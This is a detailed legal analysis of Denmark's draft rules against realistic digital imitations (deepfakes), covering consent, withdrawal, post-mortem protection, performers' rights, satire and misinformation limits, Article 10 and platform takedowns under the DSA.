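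Consent must also be given before publication. Someone who posts an imitation and gets consent a week later has published it unlawfully for that week. If the imitation shows two recognisable people, both must consent. The ministry did not mention children, so the ordinary rules on what parents may decide for them would presumably apply.

Nobody can obtain consent for a whole group at once. Under Danish copyright law's extended collective licences, an organisation that represents many authors can also license the works of non-members. The ministry kept section 73a out of this system because it saw personal characteristics as too closely tied to the person. An individual can, however, transfer by agreement the consent and the right to later use of the imitation, which is unusual for a personality right.

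### The publisher must prove it

Under the notified draft, whoever makes an imitation available must prove that the imitated person consented, as reports have said. This rule is in the ministry's notes, not in section 73a itself. Without it, the imitated person would have to prove that they never consented, which is close to impossible.

An advertiser can easily follow the rule by keeping the signed agreement, but following it is harder for people who share the advertisement. A customer who downloads a supermarket's video and reposts it has no agreement to show, and if the consent covered only the supermarket's own channels, the customer is publishing without consent. Most people would not expect this, though advertisers and celebrities would rarely want to pursue them for it.

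### What happens when somebody withdraws consent

People can withdraw consent at any time and in any form. According to the ministry, withdrawal applies only to future publication and doesn't make earlier publication unlawful. Reports have described this correctly, but it isn't obvious what "future publication" means online.

Suppose the teacher agrees in March that her school may post a video in which a digital copy of her welcomes new families, but changes her mind in June. The school clearly can't make a new video with the copy or post the March video on another site. But in July, families can still open the March video on the school's website.

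The school could argue that it published the video once, in March, with the teacher's consent. The ministry's wording supports this reading fairly well, and the reading protects people who relied on a promise, such as a film producer who can't recall a finished film. The teacher could reply that "making available" describes a continuing state, so the school makes the video available every day it stays online. If the school is right, withdrawing consent does little for her, because an old video can reach as many people as a new one.

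She may do better under the GDPR, because people who withdraw consent can normally demand erasure if the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping the data. To keep hers, the school would need another ground, such as a contract with her.

Contracts also complicate withdrawal under section 73a. The ministry wrote that people can withdraw consent they gave as part of a contract, but that the general rules of contract law then apply and withdrawal does not in itself cancel the contract. The most natural reading is that the other party must stop publishing new material but may be able to claim its money back or compensation for breach. An advertiser could argue that contract law can also postpone the withdrawal, for example until a notice period ends. The ministry's phrase "at any time" weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

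### Foreigners, Greenland and the Faroe Islands

Section 86a extends the general protection to all natural persons, including foreign nationals, whether or not they live in Denmark or have any other connection to it. A tourist, a refugee in Aarhus and an American film star would all have the same protection as the teacher. The performers' protection covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Both 2025 drafts contain these two rules.

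The film star might not be able to use Danish law against a video that somebody in California publishes for viewers there. The ministry left such questions to the general rules on jurisdiction and choice of law, and the political parties had already accepted that the protection would apply only in Denmark.

Both drafts of the bill exclude two parts of the Danish realm, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. The government could later bring the rules into force in Greenland by royal decree, in whole or in part and with changes to suit conditions there. It could not do this for the Faroe Islands, which have taken over responsibility for copyright and have their own legislation. The exclusion is territorial, so a Greenlander would still have full protection against an imitation published in Denmark. But a gap in Greenland could matter, since one of Stampe's reasons for the bill was the fake posts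 about Greenland that used Karsten Hønge's likeness.

### Fifty years after death

The general protection lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the person died. The ministry thought that an imitation soon after a death could offend the relatives and that imitations of dead people could distort the historical record. But it also thought that a permanent ban would restrict expression too much. Section 267 of the Criminal Code, which covers ordinary defamation, protects the dead for only 20 years.

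Neither draft limits the protection to people who die after the law takes effect. Viggo Kampmann, who was prime minister from 1960 to 1962, died in 1976. If the law had taken effect on 1 July 2026, as the notified draft planned, it would apparently have protected him for six months. Starting in January 2027, it won't protect him. It would protect his successor, Jens Otto Krag, who died in 1978, until the end of 2028.

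A television producer who wants to publish a realistic imitation of Krag before then needs "the consent of the person being imitated", which Krag can't give. The ministry didn't explain who can consent for him. The ministry referred to the Copyright Act's inheritance rules for the performers' protection, but section 73a doesn't refer to them.

Perhaps only consent given during the person's life counts. That follows the wording most closely, but it would prevent a widow from approving a respectful documentary about her husband. The closest relatives could decide instead, which fits the ministry's concern for their feelings. The law would then need a rule for families that disagree, such as when the widow says yes and the children say no. The drafters may have left out the inheritance rules deliberately, because heirs who inherited the right as property could also sell it.

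Even without an answer, Krag's family could report an imitation to a platform. They would not have to prove that they represent him, because anybody can report one under the DSA. The uncertainty matters more for people who want permission and for relatives who want to go to court.

### Contracts from before the law

Under the transitional rule in the notified draft, section 73a "applies to agreements concluded after the entry into force of this act". Read literally, this makes little sense, because somebody who posts a deepfake of the teacher has no agreement with her. The ministry explains that it didn't want the new rules to interfere with agreements people had already made. The rules do apply to an old agreement if the parties extend it after the start date.

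The ministry did not say what happens to deepfakes posted before the start date that are still online. If making available is a continuing state, they become unlawful on that date. That is surely the better result for a law meant to get imitations removed. But it makes the school's argument about the March video harder to accept, because "making available" would then mean a continuing state for old deepfakes and a single event for withdrawn consent. A court could defend the difference by pointing to the trust between parties who had an agreement.

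### A cloned voice from first contract to after death

Suppose L 49 keeps the notified draft's rules and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Henrik is a retired football coach whose voice most Danes recognise. He isn't a performer, so only the general protection could apply to him.

In November 2026 Henrik signs a contract that lets a supermarket chain use a clone of his voice in advertisements until the end of 2029. The chain may publish whatever the contract allows, both before and after 1 January. But if it lends the clone to a bank in February 2027, section 73a forbids the bank's advertisements because the contract doesn't cover them. The section also forbids a stranger's fake interview in Henrik's voice.

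In March 2027 Henrik signs a ten-year contract with an electricity company. The new rules apply in full to this contract. The company may publish the kinds of advertisements Henrik specifically agreed to, and it must be able to prove what he agreed to. The word "marketing" in the contract does not allow the company to make his voice recommend a political party.

In June 2028 Henrik withdraws his consent from both companies. The new right of withdrawal doesn't apply to the supermarket's older contract, so the chain can probably continue until the end of 2029 unless the contract or other law, such as the GDPR, gives him another way to stop it. If he and the chain had extended the contract in 2027, he could have relied on the new right. The electricity company has to stop publishing new advertisements with the clone. It also has to stop broadcasting the old ones on the radio, because each broadcast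 is a new publication. Advertisements it put online before June raise the same question as the school's video, and it would be safer to take them down. The contract remains in force, and the company may demand some of its money back.

Henrik dies in May 2031, with almost six years of the electricity contract left. His death does not restore the consent he withdrew. If the company asks his daughter for permission to use the clone again, it can't be sure that her consent is valid, so it should leave the clone unused. The supermarket's contract has run out, and the chain can't publish new advertisements with his voice either. Section 73a protects Henrik until 31 December 2081. After that date, the section no longer prevents anyone from publishing a realistic imitation of his voice.

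## The separate protection for performers

Section 73a would already protect performers' voices and faces, as it would anyone's. Performers would get additional rights because an imitation can also compete with them for work, which rarely happens to, for example, a teacher whose voice is cloned. The ministry wrote in the notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* that social media and streaming services carry more and more tracks with exact digital copies of musicians' vocals, which compete directly with the musicians' own songs.

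The rules below come from that notified draft, and L 49 may differ in its details.

### What performers can already stop

Section 65 of the current Act protects a performer's performance of a "literary or artistic work". Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om ophavsret*, the consolidated text of the Act, lists novels, music, plays and films among such works. Recording or publishing such a performance, or copying an existing recording of it, requires the performer's consent. The protection normally lasts for 50 years after the performance. If a recording is published within that time, the protection instead lasts for 70 years after publication for sound recordings and 50 years for films.

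A singer can therefore stop a fan from selling a concert recording, or a producer from copying her vocals from a record. A voice-cloning program, by contrast, learns from recordings what her voice is like and then generates new sound. Copying the recordings to train the program may infringe her rights, but section 65 doesn't apply to the finished song, because it contains no part of them.

Authors have broader protection than performers, because section 2 also protects their works in altered form. Danish lawmakers knew about this difference, and the notes to a 2002 amendment repeated that performers had no protection against imitation. According to the ministry, no EU directive or international treaty on copyright gives performers such protection.

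### Which section does what

The notified draft adds a new section 65a, which bans publishing realistic digital imitations of a performer's performances without consent. It also changes section 65 to extend the existing rights over recordings to people whose performances don't interpret a work.

Section 67a, which appears next to section 65a in one of the amendments, has been in the Act since 2024 and contains a duty to provide information, not a third new right. The ministry forgot at the time to add it to the list of provisions on which the Copyright Licensing Board, an administrative tribunal, can decide, and the draft corrects this. The notes also mention a new paragraph in section 63 about how long the performers' protection lasts, but neither 2025 draft contains one. Section 65a itself sets the duration.

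### Circus acts, improvisation and the word "artister"

In the Danish text among Folketinget's papers, the ministry added *eller artister* ("or *artister*") after *udøvende kunstnere*, the Act's term for performers. An *artist* in Danish is traditionally a circus or variety performer, a much narrower meaning than the English "artist", and this makes the English versions confusing. The notified draft has "performers or artists", while the translation on AEPO-ARTIS' website, *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act*, has "performing artists or performers". *Copyright extension*, a set of slides from Copenhagen Business School (Teilmann-Lock, 2025), uses the clearer translation "entertainer".

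Danish law has excluded entertainers from the protection for performers since the early 1960s. The notes to a 1960 bill defined performers as people who interpret or personify a work, including musicians, conductors, actors and readers. Acrobats, magicians and impersonators normally could not rely on the rule. A parliamentary report in 1961 explained that entertainers were too difficult to define. The Rome Convention, a 1961 treaty on performers' rights, allows countries to protect entertainers, and the ministry now wants to use that option.

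The ministry's definition of a performer covers not only circus artists but also actors, singers, dancers and anyone else who gives an artistic performance, whether or not they perform a work. It doesn't require a work partly because of AI-generated music. Danish law is unclear on whether a song without a human author can be a work, so a human singer who performs one may currently have no rights in her performance. The amended section 65 would give her those rights whether or not the song is a work.

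To deal with the problem from 1961, the ministry suggested asking whether a performance is carefully planned or rehearsed and whether it has an aesthetic or other artistic character. It excluded purely random performances, those that show only technical skill, endurance or tactics, and competitive sport in front of an audience. The protection would therefore cover a trapeze act but not a football match. Figure skating is harder to classify, because skaters rehearse their routines to music and judges mark them partly on artistic grounds. A skater might have no protection for a routine at a championship but have it for the same routine in an ice show.

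The ministry's planning criterion fits improvisation poorly, since a comedian who takes suggestions from the audience can't rehearse the answers. But the ministry's criteria are not exhaustive, and a performance with an artistic character should qualify even if it wasn't planned. Many improvisers won't need the new rule anyway, because section 65 already protects performances of works, and a jazz solo can be a work that the musician composes while playing it.

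Under the change, a television company would need an acrobat's consent to film and broadcast her act. She still could not stop another acrobat from learning the same routine.

### What counts as an imitation of a performance

Section 65a uses the same broad meaning of "digitally generated" as section 73a and the same test of realism. Unlike section 73a, it protects the performance, and the performer's voice and appearance only indirectly. According to the ministry, a digital imitation of an author reading from a book comes under section 65a, but a fake television interview in which an actor appears as a private individual does not, because the actor isn't performing anything. That interview may come under section 73a instead.

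### Nationality, duration and licences

| | Performances and recordings (section 65) | Imitations of performances (section 65a) | General protection (section 73a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Depends mainly on where the performance took place | Citizens and residents of the European Economic Area | Everyone |
| How long it lasts | 50 or 70 years from the performance or publication | 50 years after the year of death | 50 years after the year of death |
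| Consent | Ordinary copyright practice | Ordinary copyright practice | Specific, informed and open to withdrawal |
| Collective licences for non-members | Yes | Yes | No |

The ministry based eligibility for section 65a on nationality and residence because an imitation doesn't necessarily come from one performance in one place. An American singer who lives in Copenhagen would have the performers' protection, but one who lives in Los Angeles would not. For ordinary performances, a Danish order extends section 65 to countries that have joined certain treaties. The ministry did not mention a similar extension for section 65a, so the singer in Los Angeles would have to rely on the general protection.

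The ministry had a similar reason for counting the 50 years from the performer's death, since there may be no single performance from which to count. It also considered it particularly offensive to use artists' characteristics in imitations of their art without consent. Oddly, the protection against imitations can outlast a performer's rights in a real recording. Suppose a singer released a record in 1965 and dies in 2030. Her rights in the recording end in 2035, but the protection against imitations runs until the end of 2080. For 45 years, selling copies of the record would not require permission under her performer's rights, but publishing a realistic imitation would still require consent.

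Performers can sell the right in section 65a. The ministry applied the copyright rules on transfer, royalties and inheritance to this right, so a singer's heirs can license imitations after her death. Under the general protection, it is unclear who can consent after the person dies.

This also makes the performers' protection weaker in one respect. People can withdraw their consent under section 73a at any time, but the notes to section 65a refer only to existing copyright practice. A voice actor who signs away the right to imitations in a standard contract could be bound for years. The copyright rules help her a little. A transfer for one kind of use does not include others, so permission to sell her recordings doesn't by itself include permission to publish a clone, though a company that wants clones can put them in the contract. She would also keep an author's right to be named and to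 object to demeaning uses.

The ministry expected users to want imitations of many performers at once, and thought asking each one would be disproportionately difficult. It therefore opened section 65a to extended collective licences. For example, a music service that generates songs in the voices of several hundred Danish singers might need only one agreement. This is a practical way to get performers paid, but an organisation may license imitations of a singer who never joined it and objects to them. If she learns of the use, she can forbid it under the Act's general rule on such licences.

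The Copyright Licensing Board would handle disputes about these licences, and no other administrative authority could hear an appeal. The courts, not the Board, would decide whether a particular song is an unlawful imitation.

### An AI song in a known singer's voice

Suppose somebody generates a song in the voice of Freja, a well-known Danish pop singer, and uploads it to a streaming service without asking her. The lyrics and melody are new, so no songwriter has a claim. The song uses none of her recordings, so she and her record company have no claim to the track under the existing rules either.

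If the uploader had imitated only Freja's voice, for instance to read an advertisement for headphones, he would have infringed section 73a. If the song imitates a performance, he has infringed section 65a. However, Freja never performed this song. The uploader could argue that nobody can imitate a performance that did not take place, and that section 65a covers only remakes of songs she sang. The wording "a performer's performance" gives this argument some support.

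The ministry's notes are a better guide, and they support Freja's case. They justify the nationality rule and the duration of protection on the ground that an imitation may draw on many performances over a long period instead of copying one. That reasoning would make little sense if section 65a covered only remakes. A court would therefore probably apply section 65a to a new song that sounds like Freja singing, with her phrasing and her way of holding a note. If the track had her tone of voice but a flat, mechanical delivery, section 73a would fit better. Few listeners could separate her tone from her delivery, so her lawyer would be wise to cite both sections.

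It is less certain that both sections can apply to the same song. The ministry wrote that section 73a covers imitations that do not fall within section 65a, which suggests that each imitation comes under only one of them. If both sections applied, a music service with a collective licence would still need Freja's own consent under section 73a, and the collective licence would be almost useless. If only section 65a applied, Freja would have less control over her singing than the teacher has over her speaking voice. The ministry's wording points to the second result, though it seems unlikely that anyone intended it. The problem does not arise for the singer in Los Angeles, because imitations of her fall outside section 65a and can therefore come under section 73a.

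Someone who uploads an AI imitation of a musician could try to escape the ban by labelling the track an "AI version". COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the European Commission warned Denmark that such labels could also remove performers' protection. This is a serious weakness for performers, because they may lose listeners to a good imitation even when fans know it is fake.

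The other problem concerns radio stations, which the Act lets play published sound recordings without the performers' consent. The draft extends this rule to recordings of imitations. Read literally, the extended rule would let a station broadcast a fake that Freja can have removed from a streaming service, because the rule does not cover on-demand services. But copyright law normally treats something as published only if the right holder agreed to its release, so the sensible reading is that stations may play only imitations that Freja has allowed somebody to release.

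The draft gives performers one advantage over other people by applying section 52c of the Act to imitations of performances, but not to the general protection. That section makes content-sharing platforms such as YouTube responsible for what users upload, unless they have tried hard enough to get permission and to keep unlicensed material off the service. According to COMMUNIA, the Commission objected that this would in effect oblige platforms to filter for realistic imitations of performances. The ministry had acknowledged in its notes that the rule goes further than EU copyright law requires. Platforms may also find the rule hard to comply with, because filters usually compare uploads with a file of the original, and a newly generated song has no original.

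### Performers' organisations and the changes between the drafts

The ministry sent the July 2025 draft to the Danish unions for actors and musicians, to Gramex, which collects money for performers and record companies, and to Danish Voices, an association of speakers and narrators. In its notes to the notified draft, the ministry names these organisations but does not describe their replies, which Danish ministries normally summarise in a separate memorandum. The best-documented request from the creative industries came from the Danish Rights Alliance, which wanted the protection to apply even when an imitation is labelled. This would help Freja as much as the teacher.

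The notified draft does not give performers a stronger right than the July draft did. The ban in section 65a, the nationality rule and the 50-year period are the same in both. The ministry added section 65a to the list of provisions on which the Copyright Licensing Board can decide, but this was mostly a technical change, because section 65a already referred to the rules on the Board in the July draft.

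Under the new transitional rule, sections 65a and 73a do not apply to older agreements, but the extension of section 65 to circus and variety performers does. This would benefit companies that got broad clauses into their contracts early. For example, an actor who agreed in 2025 that a film company may use a digital double of her in its sequels could not invoke section 65a against those sequels unless the parties extended the contract.

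## Satire, parody and the limit for misinformation

In the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the second paragraph of section 73a waives the consent requirement for imitations that are "mainly expressions" of caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power, social criticism and the like. The same sentence withdraws this exemption if the imitation is "misinformation that may specifically seriously jeopardise the rights or essential interests of others". "Specifically" translates the Danish *konkret*, which here means that the danger must exist in the individual case, so a general worry about what deepfakes do to public debate isn't enough.

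Both 2025 drafts contain this sentence, but the ministry explained it slightly differently in each. In the notes to the July 2025 draft, which is among Folketinget's papers, it said the exception limits the ban to publications that the European Convention on Human Rights lets Denmark restrict. In the notified draft, it said satire is better protected than other imitations and the state needs stronger reasons to intervene against it. The later wording is slightly more useful to satirists in court. According to Euronews, L 49 also has both the exception and the limit, but the details below come from the notified draft.

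### The Little Mermaid and the parody rule

Danish courts dealt with parody in copyright law before anyone proposed section 73a. The best-known case concerns the Little Mermaid, the bronze statue in Copenhagen's harbour. Its sculptor, Edvard Eriksen, died in 1959, so his heirs still own the copyright. The newspaper Berlingske printed a cartoon of the statue as a zombie with an article about Danish debate culture, and later a picture of it in a face mask with an article about the coronavirus. The heirs sued and won in two courts, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on 17 May 2023.

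At the time, the Copyright Act had no general exception for parody, only a special one for content-sharing platforms. Denmark had instead relied on an unwritten principle, which the Supreme Court upheld (Foged, 2024, *Amendments to the Copyright Act enacted*).

In June 2024 the Folketing wrote the principle into the Act as section 24b, which lets people use works for parody, caricature and pastiche. However, a parody must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's legitimate interests. The ministry says a parody might do so by placing the work in a pornographic context or by linking its author to racist messages. The parodist must also have had legal access to the work. Foged reports that many of those who commented on the proposal criticised this condition because the EU's Court of Justice did not mention it in *Deckmyn*, its 2014 judgment on parody. The ministry saw nothing in EU law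 against the condition and kept it.

Section 24b would still matter under the new rules because the notified draft applies it to the performers' protection in section 65a. A comedian would rely on section 24b if he published an AI song in which the pop singer Freja praises the tax authorities, and on the exception in section 73a if he published a fake interview in which she does so.

Unlike the exception in section 73a, the one in section 24b does not mention criticism of power or society, so an earnest protest song in Freja's cloned voice is legally riskier than an earnest fake speech. But section 24b gives Freja an argument against a pornographic parody of her performance even if nobody believes it is real. A parody that nobody believes isn't misinformation, so a politician has no such argument under section 73a and would have to turn to the Criminal Code.

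The Little Mermaid case is an imperfect model for section 73a, because nobody believed the depiction of the statue as a zombie was real. In *Deckmyn*, the Court of Justice described a parody as something that recalls an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and expresses humour or mockery. A realistic digital imitation may not differ noticeably from the person it imitates.

### Satire that viewers could believe

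The ban covers only imitations that people could confuse with reality, so the exception matters only for satire that some viewers could mistake for real. The ministry wrote that the clearer it is that an imitation is satire, the more likely the exception is to apply, but clear satire hardly needs the exception because few viewers would confuse it with reality.

The exception still has some use, because many jokes look genuine at first. A fake press conference might open with ten seconds of ordinary budget talk before the finance minister announces that she has lost the money at bingo. Somebody who scrolls past after five seconds could be confused, even though the joke is clear to anybody who keeps watching. The exception should also cover a realistic video of the prime minister praising liquorice ice cream in absurdly solemn terms, because it might fool a few thousand people but would put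 nobody in serious danger.

In its notes to the bill, the ministry narrowed the exception by defining every item on the list, including criticism of power, as a clear expression of humour, entertainment or ridicule. It mentioned irony, sarcasm and obvious exaggeration as ways to achieve a comic effect. This describes parody reasonably well, but criticism of power doesn't have to be funny. An environmental group might publish a realistic video in which a minister soberly apologises for missing a climate target. Section 73a itself would seem to exempt the video as criticism of power, but the definition in the notes would not.

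A court should follow the section here. If criticism of power had to be comic, the phrase would add almost nothing to "satire", and it would be strange to give a joke about a minister more protection than a serious accusation. The group would still have to make clear that the minister never gave the apology.

The word "mainly" excludes imitations in which the satire is only an excuse. For example, an advertisement in which a cloned celebrity tells a joke before recommending a product is still mainly an advertisement, and adding a joke to a fake nude of a colleague doesn't make it mainly satire.

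### When satire becomes misinformation

The ministry defined misinformation as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could endanger or harm other people's life, reputation, health or property. One of its examples is a caricature in which a realistic imitation of the chief of police urges people to take the law into their own hands. Another is a parody in which a well-known politician accuses a particular person or group of a crime, if it isn't clear that it is a parody. The ministry also mentioned an imitation of a celebrity that encourages people to make specific, large financial transactions.

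In these examples, the video mainly endangers people other than the person it shows. The misinformation limit also protects the imitated person's reputation, but only against "particularly significant damage". That could mean losing a job or income, or a serious effect on the person's public image because the imitation links them to illegal or widely condemned acts.

The teacher could probably meet this requirement. If the pupil says the video of her insulting her class was only a joke, the teacher can reply that parents who think it is real may demand her dismissal. She is also a private individual, and the ministry wrote that courts must consider who the target is, because politicians, prominent officials and sometimes business leaders have to tolerate more criticism.

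In most cases the outcome would depend on how obvious the satire is. Courts may consider the graphic quality and the words, actions, objects, places and people in the imitation. For videos, the ministry wanted courts to emphasise that the satire should be clear from both the pictures and the sound, since people often get only one of them.

This standard is hard for comedy to meet, because comedy often depends on saying ridiculous things with a serious face. With the sound off, the finance minister's bingo speech looks like any other press conference. The satirist could add subtitles or put a bingo machine on the lectern, but a court should also consider that a viewer who can't hear the speech learns nothing false from it. Sound without the picture is more dangerous, because someone who only hears a cloned voice accusing a named man of a crime can't see the clown costume that shows it's a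 joke.

A publisher can break section 73a without knowing that an imitation is dangerous misinformation, so even a satirist who thought everybody would get the joke can break it. Satirists will find this risk hard to judge because they can't test a joke on the public before publishing it.

A clear label would reduce this risk, at least under the notified draft. However, according to Digital Policy Alert, the European Commission said in February 2026 that labels required by the AI Act should not influence the assessment of resemblance, false appearance or likelihood of confusion. If Denmark follows the Commission, the ban will cover more labelled satire, which will then have to rely on the exception. Courts should still be able to consider the label when they assess how dangerous the satire is, because that is a different question from whether the imitation resembles the person.

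### Justitia's objection

Justitia, a Danish think tank that works on civil liberties and the rule of law, criticised the misinformation limit in its reply to the consultation on the July 2025 draft. Katrine Daugaard, a member of parliament for Liberal Alliance, raised the criticism with the culture minister on 14 October 2025 in a written question, Folketinget's *KUU alm. del Spørgsmål 29* (2025). According to the question, Justitia feared that the limit could create uncertainty about satire and criticism of power, especially because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation".

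The ministry's definition of misinformation, in the notes to the notified draft, resolves only part of this. The definition is not in section 73a, so a satirist who reads only the Act won't find it. It also covers misleading information, and satire misleads almost by design because it exaggerates. The definition already includes a possible danger to others, which section 73a then requires again in a stronger form.

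The government's better reply is that a false statement in a satirical video brings back the ban only if there is also a serious danger in the individual case. Danish courts already apply open standards such as "improper" manipulation in the Criminal Code and "good marketing practice", and they could learn to apply this one. Until they have decided some cases, though, satirists and platforms will have to guess how the courts will apply it.

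Platforms have a reason to remove an imitation when they are unsure whether it is lawful. They usually lose very little by removing a lawful joke, whereas leaving an unlawful imitation online could expose them to a claim. Stampe told Ritzau that the courts will have to decide whether something is satire or whether somebody is using satire as an excuse, B.T. reported. Platforms will normally decide long before a court does, so the uncertainty would be a practical problem for free speech even if the courts eventually interpreted the limit narrowly.

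Platforms may remove too little rather than too much. Danish experts told Tech Policy Press that takedown requests to large platforms rarely work. Both problems could occur at once if a platform ignores a teacher's report but acts within an hour on one from a minister's office.

Politicians could support such a report with the ministry's own example of damage to reputation. A satirical video that shows a minister accepting a suitcase full of cash links her to an illegal act and may affect her public image, as political satire about corruption normally does. In court, the satirist could reply that the joke was clear, that a minister must tolerate more than other people and that the damage was not particularly significant. These are good arguments, but they help less if the video is removed during an election campaign and restored a month later.

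The ministry could have reduced this risk by letting politicians rely on the misinformation limit only when a video endangers somebody's life, health or property, while keeping reputation as a ground for private individuals. A minister can call a press conference to deny that she took a bribe, but a teacher can't. However, a convincing fake could still ruin a politician's career before anyone believed the denial.

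### Is there evidence of a threat to democracy?

Daugaard also asked how the government would prevent unintended consequences for freedom of expression and information, and whether it had documented concrete cases of deepfakes threatening democracy in Denmark. The question was still unanswered in the parliament's register entry from October 2025 (Folketinget, *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 29*, 2025), but she had only recently asked it, and ministers normally have several weeks to reply.

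In the notified draft later that month, the ministry answered the concern about free expression essentially by pointing to the exception itself and to the instruction that courts must interpret it in line with the human rights convention. It offered little evidence for its general warnings about trust and democratic debate, and gave no example of a deepfake that had damaged either in Denmark. It argued that the public's "very limited experience" with this form of expression made the potential for damage greater.

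A year later, Stampe gave more concrete examples: the video of herself and the fake posts with Karsten Hønge's likeness. They show that people imitate Danish politicians, but not that the imitations changed a vote, a decision or many people's beliefs.

The bill doesn't depend on evidence that deepfakes harm democracy, because it also protects individuals, and what happened to Marie Watson was serious whether or not it had that effect. The lack of evidence matters more for satire, because the government most needs the argument about democracy when it restricts political expression, and it has mainly offered a prediction. The prediction may well be right, since the fakes are getting better and cheaper, but a court would want to know what danger the particular video created.

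### How Article 10 would affect a court's decision

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and Denmark made the convention part of its law in 1992. The state may restrict expression only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's reputation or rights, and is necessary in a democratic society.

Justitia's concern about definitions is relevant to whether the law provides for the restriction clearly enough. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. Section 73a would probably meet this standard, because the ministry's notes contain examples and Danish courts take such notes seriously. The aim of the restriction should also cause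 few problems, so most cases would depend on whether the restriction is necessary.

The ministry found no judgment in which the human rights court had ruled directly on realistic digital imitations, so it relied on older cases about art, including *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). That case was about a painting of politicians and other public figures naked in sexual positions, with faces cut from newspaper photographs. An Austrian politician shown in the painting had persuaded his country's courts to ban its exhibition. The human rights court found that the ban violated Article 10, because satire naturally exaggerates and distorts reality to provoke.

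The judgment helps satirists because it protects even crude and humiliating pictures of politicians. But the court also stressed that the painting obviously did not try to depict reality. A satirist who publishes a convincing deepfake can't make that argument, so the judgment helps less the more realistic the imitation is.

Satirists can partly answer this with *De Haes and Gijsels v. Belgium* (1997), which the ministry also cited. In that case, the court held that Article 10 protects the form of an expression as well as its content. Realism is sometimes part of the point, for instance when a comedian makes a deepfake of a politician to show how easily anyone could make one, which a drawing would not show. However, the comedian could disclose the fake at the start without weakening the point much, and a court might reasonably expect that.

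A Danish court would therefore have to consider whether the video was funny, whether it contributed to a political debate, how much criticism its target must tolerate, how many viewers were likely to believe it and what could happen if they did. The human rights court gives politicians the least protection against criticism and private individuals the most, with civil servants in between. A Danish court should therefore accept more confusion from a joke about a minister's policies than from one about a teacher's private life.

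### Stampe's video on a satire page

Stampe acknowledged that the video someone made from her profile picture might have ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satire page. Still, she told Ritzau it was very transgressive to see her body and face, and even a picture she had taken herself, turned into something that wasn't her but that people might mistake for her.

She has a fairly good argument that the video was a realistic imitation. People who stop watching early miss the word at the end, and copies posted elsewhere don't show the name of the page. Whether the exception applies then depends mostly on what she seemed to say, which B.T. did not report.

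An AI-generated video of a politician promising every village in Denmark its own opera house would probably be lawful. Some people might believe it, but it would hardly put her or anyone else in serious danger. She would have a much stronger case for removal if the video showed her admitting that she had stolen public money, and only a word in the last second suggested that it was fake.

The exception depends on deception and danger, not on how transgressive the minister finds the video or on the feeling of losing control over one's own face. When she presented the bill, she may therefore have used an example that it would allow. She conceded that drawing the line will be difficult and said she respects Denmark's very strong tradition of satire.

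Her right in the photograph might not help her either. The parody rule in section 24b also applies to some rights related to copyright. If it applies to photographs like hers, the satirist could rely on it, provided he had legal access to the picture, which a public profile would normally give him. He would not have to be mocking the photograph itself, since Berlingske won even though it wasn't mocking the Little Mermaid.

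### A party's video of the prime minister

Political parties can use the same technology against their opponents. For example, an opposition party might publish a realistic AI video a week before an election. In it, the prime minister stands at her usual lectern and announces that the state will take over every private summer house in Denmark. The party's logo appears at the end, and the party says it was exaggerating her tax policy to criticise it.

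The video uses exaggeration to criticise those in power, so the party has a good argument that the exception applies. The prime minister could reply that the logo comes too late and that many owners of summer houses will believe the announcement. But the misinformation limit also requires a serious danger to somebody's rights or essential interests. An unpopular policy is neither illegal nor widely condemned as immoral, so the damage to her reputation is probably not serious enough. Article 10 also gives particularly strong protection to political speech before an election. The video would probably be lawful, although the party would be wise to add a clear label.

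The prime minister might argue that the video endangers the election because people could vote on the basis of something she never said. The ministry justified the bill partly as a defence of democracy, but its list of interests includes life, health, privacy, reputation and property, and not fair elections. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add voters' interest in accurate information. It should be cautious about this because parties routinely exaggerate their opponents' policies during campaigns, and a broad interest in accurate information could bring many political disputes to court.

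The answer changes if the prime minister in the video tells people to withdraw their savings from a named bank, because this closely resembles the ministry's example about financial transactions. It also changes if she says that polling stations will stay open for an extra day. A viewer who believes her may miss the election, and voting is a right even on a narrow reading of section 73a. The party could hardly defend either video by calling it satire afterwards, unless the joke had been clear to viewers.

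## Removal from platforms and compensation in court

Section 73a would make it illegal to publish the video of the teacher, but it has no procedure for getting the video removed. The ministry relied on the DSA for that. Lexology's *Online Safety Regulation* (2026), a legal reference guide, says the DSA is directly effective in every member state and has applied generally since February 2024. According to B.T., a central aim of L 49 is to get platforms to remove unlawful imitations quickly. The Danish provisions below come from the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, and L 49 may differ from them.

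### Reporting the video

Suppose a pupil has posted the video on a large social network whose European head office is in Ireland. Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service, which is one that stores material for its users, to offer an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The teacher has to explain why the video is illegal and identify exactly where it is, usually by giving its web address. She must also give her name and email address and confirm that she believes the report is accurate and complete.

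She can do this without a lawyer. She could write that the video is a realistic digital imitation of her face and voice, that she never agreed to its publication and that section 73a forbids publishing it without her consent. She could also link to the clip on the school's website that the pupil used, so that a moderator who has never met her can compare the two.

Choosing the right form could be harder. Many platforms have a separate form for copyright complaints, on which people must identify the work they own. The teacher owns no work, so the general form for illegal content suits her better, even though her right would come from the Copyright Act.

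The platform must confirm that it has received the report, decide on it carefully and without undue delay, and tell her the result and how she can challenge it. If it removes the video, it must give the pupil its reasons, and he can also complain, for instance by arguing that the video is satire.

Platforms often check first whether a post breaks their own rules. Removal under those rules can be better for the teacher because it usually applies everywhere. If the video breaks only Danish law, the platform may just hide it from users in Denmark.

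### Why a specific rule makes the report stronger

The teacher could already report the video as identity abuse or defamation, but section 73a would make her report harder to dismiss.

Under Article 16, a report counts as giving the platform knowledge of illegal content only if a careful provider can see that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A report under section 73a is more likely to meet this condition than one about identity abuse, because a moderator in Dublin wouldn't have to decide what is "improper" under Danish law.

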